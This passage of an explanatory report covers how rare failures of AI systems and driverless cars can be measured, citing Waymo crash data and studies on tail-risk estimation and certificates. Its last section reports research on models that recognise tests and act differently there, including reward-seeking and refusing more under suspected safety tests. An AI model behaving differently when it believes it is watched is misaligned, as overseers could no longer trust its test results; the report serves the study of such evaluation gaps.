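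Most of the arithmetic so far assumes that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that it misses 10% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, 10 million answers will include about ten dangerous ones, and the grader will catch about nine. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless answers, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct. Anyone who counted every flag as a dangerous answer would overestimate the failure rate about a thousandfold.

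If m is the proportion of failures that the grader misses and f the proportion of good answers that it wrongly flags, it flags answers at a rate of

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

When p is much smaller than f, this is practically equal to f. The grader would flag about one answer in 1,000 whether the chatbot failed once in a million times or never. Subtracting f from the result would help only if the testers knew f to within about one part in a million, which would require an enormous test of the grader.

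People can instead reread everything the grader flags. Checking 10,000 flagged answers at two minutes each would take one person about eight working weeks. False alarms therefore take a lot of time, but they don't have to make the result inaccurate.

Missed failures are a more serious problem, because a run with no detected failures limits only the rate of failures that the grader can catch. If the grader misses a fraction m of failures, then after n tests with no detected failures, the 95% upper limit on the real failure rate is about 3/(n(1 − m)). A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the number of tests required. If it misses every failure of some kind, no number of tests can show how often that kind occurs. For example, a program that checks the office agent's addresses against the staff directory will approve an email to the wrong one of two employees called Smith, because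 both addresses are in the directory.

It is also hard to measure m, because testers need a collection of real failures, which they lack when failures are rare. Adding a second grader helps less than it would if the two graders' mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, two graders that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only 1%. But Littlewood describes experiments in which programs written separately to do the same job tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder. Two graders built on similar language models probably miss many of the same failures too.

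### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the largest real trial of this approach. Miles are easy to count, and a serious crash is easier to recognise than a misleading email. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles would be enough. Their standard was the 2013 US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

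By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least this safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Real cars will be in some fatal crashes, and estimating the rate then takes much longer. To know it to within 20%, with 95% confidence, researchers would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common, so they require far fewer miles:

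| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars are better than human drivers, if their rate is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The mileages in the last row would give the cars an 80% chance of demonstrating their advantage. For deaths, 5 billion miles would give them only a 50% chance. An advantage of 5% would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release.

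### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now has enough miles to test much of this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company publishes the percentage by which its crash rates fall below human ones and the number of crashes this represents. Together these imply roughly the following counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
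|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

Chance can't explain the difference between Waymo and human drivers in the first row. The top of the 95% range for Waymo's long-run rate is about nine serious crashes over this distance, which would still be about 85% below the human figure. It is still uncertain whether the comparison is fair.

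Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same counties, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of the first 56.7 million miles. Its reviewers did not assess the later totals.

An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large benefit. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

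Even here, grading took a lot of work. The researchers started with reports from several companies and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. That left 736 crashes, and they judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 159 of them to the police. They always counted crashes in which an airbag went off, but usually left out those in which somebody complained of pain and then walked away.

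Most of Waymo's serious crashes seem to have been other people's fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user hit the Waymo, 48 times from behind. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers were, which counts against the idea that they brake in ways that surprise people.

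Some of the harm a car does may never appear in its crash rate. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo excludes crashes like this one, in which nothing touched its car, from its comparison with human drivers because police data on those drivers exclude them too. This makes the comparison consistent, but a car could cause many such crashes without its rate changing.

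### Waymo's record on deaths

Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal crashes through August 2026, according to a Texas injury lawyer's review of public records. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, stresses that nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of them:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of which was an empty Waymo. A passenger in another vehicle died. NBC Bay Area reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo.
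- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcycle hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. A second vehicle then struck the rider.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he came into contact with an empty Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) attributes this account to the police.

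The total may have risen since. In Phoenix on 16 November 2026, a speeding vehicle hit a stopped Waymo, and one person went to hospital with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026).

Two of the three crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. At the average US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. The difference is not statistically significant, because two fatal crashes are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The comparison is also rough, since the US figure counts deaths on every kind of road, while Waymo's miles come from city streets.

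There are no confirmed cases of a Waymo causing a death. By the rule of three, zero such deaths in 271.3 million miles would give a 95% upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human average. That average includes deaths that somebody else caused, so a fair comparison would exclude them, which would lower the human rate and increase the miles required.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but only to the extent that simulations of a small set of past crashes are a good guide to future ones.

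Waymo's total mileage rose by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion. A larger fleet would get there sooner, but the cars would have been in general use for years by the time researchers had observed the 96 deaths they needed.

### Roads, mileage and changing software

The results apply to the places where Waymo has been driving and, like any rate claim, may not hold elsewhere. The 271.3 million miles come from five urban areas, none with much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected standing water, slowed down, drove on and ended up in a creek. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 cars for a software update, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Problem Is Getting Harder to Ignore* (The Dallas Express, 2026).

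The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating their average benefits the public, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

Another concern is that IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. US companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not how far their cars drove, so IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for companies that don't publish their mileage. Still, a false total could hardly explain the result, because Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about twentyfold if its cars were no better than human drivers at avoiding serious crashes. Independent figures would matter more in a close comparison, such as one between two robotaxi companies.

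Many of the miles are also driven without passengers, including nearly half of those in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen by about as much as injuries. This answers the concern well for injuries in general, but empty seats could still account for some of the reduction in serious injuries.

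Changes to the software are harder to dismiss. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of a February 2026 filing, lists the driving system as "Version 10", while Platform Aeronaut's copy of a June filing lists "Version 11". Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. The pooled miles show how the service has performed so far, but they are weaker evidence about the latest release, since an update could have introduced a new fault.

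Under Littlewood's cautious rule, the count would restart with each release. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month. Human drivers would have between three and four serious-injury crashes over that distance, so one month without any would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a new version was no worse than human drivers on serious injuries. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months without a fatal crash, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

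An update also does not always fix the problem it targets. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after several attempts to correct the behaviour.

### The safeguards around the driving software

Waymo's record doesn't show that testing alone is enough, because its cars also have engineered safeguards. The company limits where they can drive and designs them to keep to the speed limit. A car can contact a human agent for more information when it encounters something unusual. Each new version must also meet the company's safety criteria before release, which cover the vehicle's design and operation as well as its driving.

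These measures don't always work. The Waymo on US 101 had got past a restriction that should have kept it off the freeway, and then created a hazard by stopping. In Miami, a passenger described a car that braked sharply at the edge of its permitted area and blocked a freeway entrance for 45 minutes.

The mileage measures the driving software and its safeguards together, including their failures, so it can't show how well the software would drive without the safeguards. If Waymo wanted to remove a restriction, for example to let its cars drive in snow, it would need new evidence for the conditions the restriction had excluded.

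## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A tester who only counts failures learns little from each test. If the office agent refuses to reveal the payroll, the tester records a pass, whether the agent had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing it. Several research teams have therefore tried to estimate that chance and use it to predict how often a model will fail over far more uses than anyone could test.

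### A probability for each query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. A tester can measure this by sending the query many times and counting the bad answers. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can instead choose one bad answer in advance and multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens. This is faster because it takes a single run of the model, but it misses every other wording of the same answer.

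Small elicitation probabilities add up. If the model answers n queries once each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. For 100,000 queries that each have p = 10⁻⁵, this comes to 63%, although no single query is at all likely to fail.

Jones and colleagues focus on the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. This risk matters most when an attacker can find the query that works best and keep sending it.

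### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in many kinds of data settle into one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line:

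log(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. The riskiest of n queries should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast of that score,

ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The theory doesn't guarantee that language models follow the Gumbel pattern rather than one of the other two, so the main evidence for the line is how accurate its forecasts are.

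Suppose the company writes 1,000 messages that an outsider might send to get the payroll out of the office agent. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, the tenth riskiest has one in 100,000, and the scores in between lie on a straight line. The line then gives these figures:

| Number of messages | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −2.44 | 0.001% |
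| 1,000 (from the test) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.42 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.91 | 8.3% |

The score rises by 0.51 each time the number of messages grows tenfold. An ordinary test that sent each of the original 1,000 messages once would have less than a 2% chance of producing any leak. But among 100,000 such messages, the company should expect at least one to produce a leak about once in every 12 times it is sent.

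The forecast relies on only ten scores. If the line had reached 0.3% at 1,000 messages instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 would have been 23%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others was to produce one particular harmful answer. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them.

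The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real figure 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A bias towards overestimates is safer, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands.

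A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of the harmful information, which is closer to what a developer cares about. This required sampling each query at least 100 times. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but their experiments checked it only up to about a thousand times the number of queries in the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

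### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed with importance sampling, an established way to estimate rare events. They collect answers from a less safe version of the model, which gives bad answers often, and then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models.

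Let t(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and u(x) the probability that the less safe version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model's chance of a harmful answer is the sum of t(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by u(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ t(x) h(x) = Σ u(x) × [t(x)/u(x)] × h(x).

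The right-hand side averages over answers from the less safe version, with each harmful answer counting as t(x)/u(x) instead of 1. A tester can therefore sample from the less safe version, add up the harmful answers' weights and divide by the total number of samples.

Suppose the office agent can give only two answers to a message asking for the payroll:

| Answer | Original model | Less safe version | Weight if harmful |
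|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the payroll | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Refuses | 0.9999 | 0.5 | (not harmful, counts as 0) |

The average is 0.5 × 0.0002 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.0001, exactly the original model's rate, so the estimate is unbiased. A sample of 100 answers from the less safe version would contain about 50 leaks and typically give a figure within about 10% of the truth. Direct sampling would need about a million answers to be as precise.

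The saving is much smaller in practice because a real model can give a harmful answer in countless ways, each with its own weight, and a few large weights can dominate the total. Angell and colleagues made their less safe versions by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly removing it so that the model refused less often. An automatic search chose how much to remove. These versions let them match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

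The method requires the model's weights, so a developer can use it but most outside auditors can't.

### What 10,000 answers revealed

Angell and colleagues also sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The requests contained no tricks to get past the models' training. The table compares the results with those of a common test that collects one answer per request and has the model always pick the most probable next fragment.

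| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. The 74% therefore mostly shows how many requests have a risk of roughly one in 10,000 or more. It does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually gives harmful answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls this kind of risk "concealed risk" because the most probable answer is safe and doesn't reveal it. It found that concealed risk made up most of the total risk in stronger models with more safety training.

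Grader mistakes could explain part of the rise. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests that received only harmless answers. But it flagged no answers to 82% of the requests given to Olmo-3-7B. If its false-alarm rate is the same for every model and request, false alarms can account for at most 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%.

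The wording of a request greatly affected the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one demeaning request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst rewrite, about 300 million times higher. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but a follow-up with direct sampling confirmed the general result. In 100 attempts each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of requests in their original wording and to 61% in the worst rewrite.

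A very low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore almost no reassurance about the request in general. These probabilities are useful to a developer only when measured over many wordings, as in the extrapolation method.

### Dividing a rare failure into stages

These methods are hard to check on very rare failures because nobody knows the true rate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) addressed this by using tiny models with one, two or four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type and selected next tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They then tested how well each method could estimate those rates from only 65,536 runs of the model.

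Importance sampling, which chooses inputs more likely to cause the rare output, did best. But it can only reweight failures it finds, so if it finds none, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's alternative splits the model's internal activity in each run into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

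Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest outputs. They tried multilevel splitting, which treats a one-in-a-billion event as, for example, nine one-in-ten events in a row. The program generates many possible internal states, keeps the tenth that come closest to the failure, makes varied copies of those and repeats the process until some reach it. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

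*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, whose tasks already come in stages. Suppose that to leak the payroll, the office agent has to open the file, copy the figures into a message and send it to an outsider. The company tests each step 100 times, starting with the earlier steps already done, and sees no failure. If the probability of the whole leak were one in a million or more, the chance of such a clean record would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 tests support a claim that would take 3 million by the rule of three. (The full formula adds a factor that allows for repeated attempts.)

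This is the largest saving any of these methods offers, but it depends on two strong conditions. First, every route to the leak must pass through all three steps, which isn't the case if the agent can share the whole folder with an outsider. Second, the tests of each step must reflect how the agent behaves when it has reached that step by itself. An agent that opened the payroll because a stranger's email told it to is probably much more likely to send the figures than one whose tester opened the file for it.

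### What a certificate certifies

Some researchers attach a formal guarantee to their estimates and call the result a certificate. What it guarantees depends on which inputs it covers.

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes C3LLM, a method for certifying models against conversations in which somebody tries to get dangerous information through a series of questions. For each of 68 scenarios, the team collected 100 related questions and set rules for drawing a random sequence from them. Under one rule, the questions move towards the dangerous topic when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses. The certificate is a 95% confidence interval, based on 50 conversations, for the chance that a conversation drawn this way produces a dangerous answer.

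For DeepSeek-R1, the typical interval in cybercrime scenarios was as high as 72–94%. Amazon's Nova Premier had the best result, an upper limit of 7.1% under two of the rules. But with 50 conversations, the upper limit can't be lower than 7.1% even if there are no failures, so a much safer model could not have scored better.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling error for a single prompt. It builds a tree of the model's possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks each complete answer with a fixed grader. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 70% and the bad ones 12%, the other 18% is unresolved, so the chance of an acceptable answer must lie between 70% and 88%. These limits are certain, provided one accepts the grader's definition of a bad answer.

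Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether five open-weight models would leak private email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the model's chance of a bad answer was above 10%, and safe otherwise. On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random sampling, using less than a quarter of the computation. It proved far fewer prompts safe overall, and at most one out of 300 for three of the five models. "Safe" is also a low standard, because it allows a model to give a bad answer up to 10% of the time.

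The tree grows very quickly with the length of the answer, so BEAVER limited answers to 16 or 32 fragments, roughly a sentence or two. To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on 300 randomly chosen combinations of a request and a set of hostile instructions. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such combinations in the email task were risky for every model. This guarantee again applies only to a list the researchers had written, and an attacker might use something else.

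Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search a similar tree for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The total is only a lower limit, because the search may have missed some harmful answers. In one experiment it was about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation gave an upper limit of 26%, so the real figure could have been anywhere in between. Someone who saw only the lower limit might think the model was extraordinarily safe.

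Other certificates give upper limits for systems in ordinary use. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses N sample cases to put an upper limit on the risk of a model working behind a guard. If the system fails in none of them, the 95% limit is about 3/N, the same rule of three that applies to direct counting. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tried to certify error rates on several kinds of task. Of the 51 certificates that one method issued for strict targets, 47 were for producing data in JSON format. At targets of 10% or below, the other tasks got almost none.

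### Ways the estimates can fail

All these methods assume that test queries come from the same mix as the queries in later use. Deployment simulation can help by supplying recent real conversations, but an attacker will deliberately depart from the mix. In the earlier example, an attacker who finds the message that works 8.3% of the time needs only 27 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the payroll. C3LLM's rule for reacting to refusals allows for some adaptation, but a real attacker can invent questions not among the 100.

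Extrapolation also assumes that the riskiest queries follow the same pattern as less risky ones. Suppose one message in 50,000 quotes a certain old password, and the office agent almost always leaks the payroll in response. A test of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of including no such message, and in that case the ten highest scores would not reveal the problem. Yet 100,000 messages would contain about two. Hidden triggers planted in a model are an extreme case.

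Importance sampling has a similar weakness if the less safe version fails differently from the original. Suppose the original agent also leaks the payroll in a second way, by misreading a file name, with a probability of three in 10,000. Making the agent more willing to obey harmful requests might make this mistake rarer, say three in 10 million. Each such leak would then have a weight of 1,000. In a run of 1,000 samples, the tester would almost always see no leaks of this kind and report a rate of one in 10,000, a quarter of the true figure. About one run in 3,300 would include such a leak, which would push the estimate to about 100%. The average over all runs would be correct, but a tester who does only one run would almost certainly underestimate the risk.

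Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing in the original model's probabilities, or by letting the original model finish answers that the less safe version has started. Every answer the original model could give then remains possible, though some may still be too rare to appear in the sample.

Nor does reweighting correct the grader, whose false alarms can still swamp a rare failure just as they do in direct counting.

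### The lowest rates so far

Strong assurance, on the scale that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, means a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹. Some of the published figures are that low or lower, but they describe very different things:

| Work | Lowest figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 10⁻⁹, checked by direct sampling | One next fragment from a tiny model on artificial inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | About 10⁻⁴, checked by direct sampling | Answers by a small chat model to one wording of a request |
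| Angell and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻¹², unchecked | The same |
| Wang and colleagues | 7.1%, upper limit | Conversations drawn from a fixed set of questions |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 10%, threshold for "safe" | Short answers to one prompt |

None of these comes close to providing strong assurance for a real system. The estimates that have been checked reach 10⁻⁹ only in models far too small to be useful, and the upper limits for real chat models are tens of millions of times higher than that. Wang and colleagues could lower their limit by sampling more conversations, but to reach 10⁻⁹ they would need about 3.7 billion conversations without a failure.

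The methods are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe, because showing that it is unsafe requires only a lower limit on the rate of harmful answers. The highest lower limit Nazeri and colleagues report is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, for a request for criminal advice to a small Llama model. If users sent that request ten million times a day, the model would give at least 13 harmful answers a day on average, and its developer would have good reason to fix it without knowing the exact rate.

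## Whether tests still predict behaviour as models grow more capable

A developer that estimates a failure rate from tests assumes that the model will behave the same way in use. A more capable model may make that assumption less reliable because it is better at spotting tests. It may also make fewer mistakes in both tests and use. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because researchers use "evaluation awareness" for three things that may not occur together: being able to tell a test from real work, saying so, and acting differently as a result.

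### How large the gap can be

Suppose the office agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person in 1% of the tasks it takes for real work, but in only 0.1% of those it takes for tests. It recognises 90% of the company's tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its failure rates are then:

- in tests, 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%
- in use, 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%

The agent fails about five times as often as the tests suggest. In general, let a be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let g be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test, and f its failure rate when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike,

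failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (a − b)(f − g).

The gap disappears if either bracket is zero, meaning that the model can't tell tests from real work or that it behaves the same in both. The argument from identical records is about the extreme case, in which a model recognises every test and never fails one.

What a model says about being tested is only indirect evidence about a and b, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic. A monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

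### How well open models recognise a test

The widest survey so far is *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, by Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026). They ran eight experiments on 37 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Some experiments used only a few of the models, but in the broadest one, all 37 judged whether each of 500 chat conversations came from a test or from real use.

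The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

Much of this ability came from recognising the format of tests, which often look like exam questions. Nayan and colleagues used a second set of 5,733 prompts to separate format from purpose, including real requests laid out like exam questions and test questions in casual language. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 also seems to have relied on format when it recognised OpenAI's traditional tests.

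In another experiment, researchers asked models whether a developer was overseeing them and then reworded the questions. After rewording, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98). The information was still inside the model, although its answers no longer reflected it. A tester who only asks a model whether it is being tested can therefore miss information that the model might use in other ways.

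### Size, family and training

In the chat experiment, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies, raised it by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. Based on the size trend, a model would have to be roughly 5 to 270 times larger to achieve the same gain. Letting Qwen3 models reason at length before answering made no reliable difference.

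Other studies disagree about whether evaluation awareness changes predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it does in 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters. It left out the Qwen family because their results were anomalous, which it linked to earlier reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no smooth trend. In Qwen 2.5, the internal signal of evaluation awareness rose, fell and partly recovered as the models got larger. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily, from an AUROC of 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

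The largest Gemma 2 model was nevertheless among the best at recognising tests in the experiment by Nayan and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the studies used different material, and one measured internal activity while the other measured answers. But together they make it hard to defend a general law that larger models are more aware of tests. All these models are also far smaller than the leading ones, where the size trend may not hold. A new model's family and training may therefore matter more than its size, and the company has to measure awareness again after each change.

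### What models do when they suspect a test

Nayan and colleagues tested whether awareness changes behaviour by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four versions that changed the apparent setting. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, as one might expect if models behave better when watched, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real.

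On average, models were slightly safer when told "this is real" than when told "a grader will assess this". If those prompts stand for use and testing, the averages don't support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that test scores overstate how safely models behave in use. Some individual models did change a great deal. For example, calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points. The results also depended on the grading method. Of 140 comparisons, 21 showed significant changes when a language model graded the responses, but only one did when grading was by keyword search.

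The same caution applies to a closer study of one model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It refused outright 16.5% of the time when a task was real and 10.7% when the same task was hypothetical. Its compliance rate hardly changed, from 11.2% on real tasks to 11.4% on hypothetical ones, because ambiguous answers rose by almost as much as refusals fell.

Across models, being able to recognise tests didn't go together with acting on that recognition either. The models best at recognising tests were the least affected by changes in how a harmful request was presented, with a correlation of −0.79 that was almost as strong after controlling for model size. In the formula, models with a high a tended to have a small f − g. This was the only significant correlation of the 15 between different measures of awareness and its effects.

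A further experiment directly changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing it towards the pattern associated with tests made the model comply with harmful requests 7.5 percentage points more often, and pushing it the other way reduced compliance by the same amount. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. So the internal signal can affect behaviour, but here it made the model less safe, whereas critics of testing worry that models act more safely when they detect a test.

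### Suspecting a safety test or a capability test

When a model's reasoning includes a suspicion that it is being tested, it may also include a guess about what the tester wants. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made the model mention testing, and sorted the runs by what the model wrote in its reasoning.

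| What the model wrote about being tested | Share of runs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| The user may be testing its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user may be testing its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Across runs of the same request, the model complied 57% of the time when it suspected a test of its abilities and 25% when it suspected a test of its safety. Presumably it has a reason to do the task well if it thinks its abilities are being tested, and to refuse if it thinks its safety is.

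Across all runs, the model refused 44.7% of the time, ten points more than in the runs with no mention of a test. If the model behaved in use as it did in those runs, this test would overstate its refusal rate by ten points. Most tests would probably overstate it by less, because Zhuang and Aranguri picked the requests that aroused the most suspicion.

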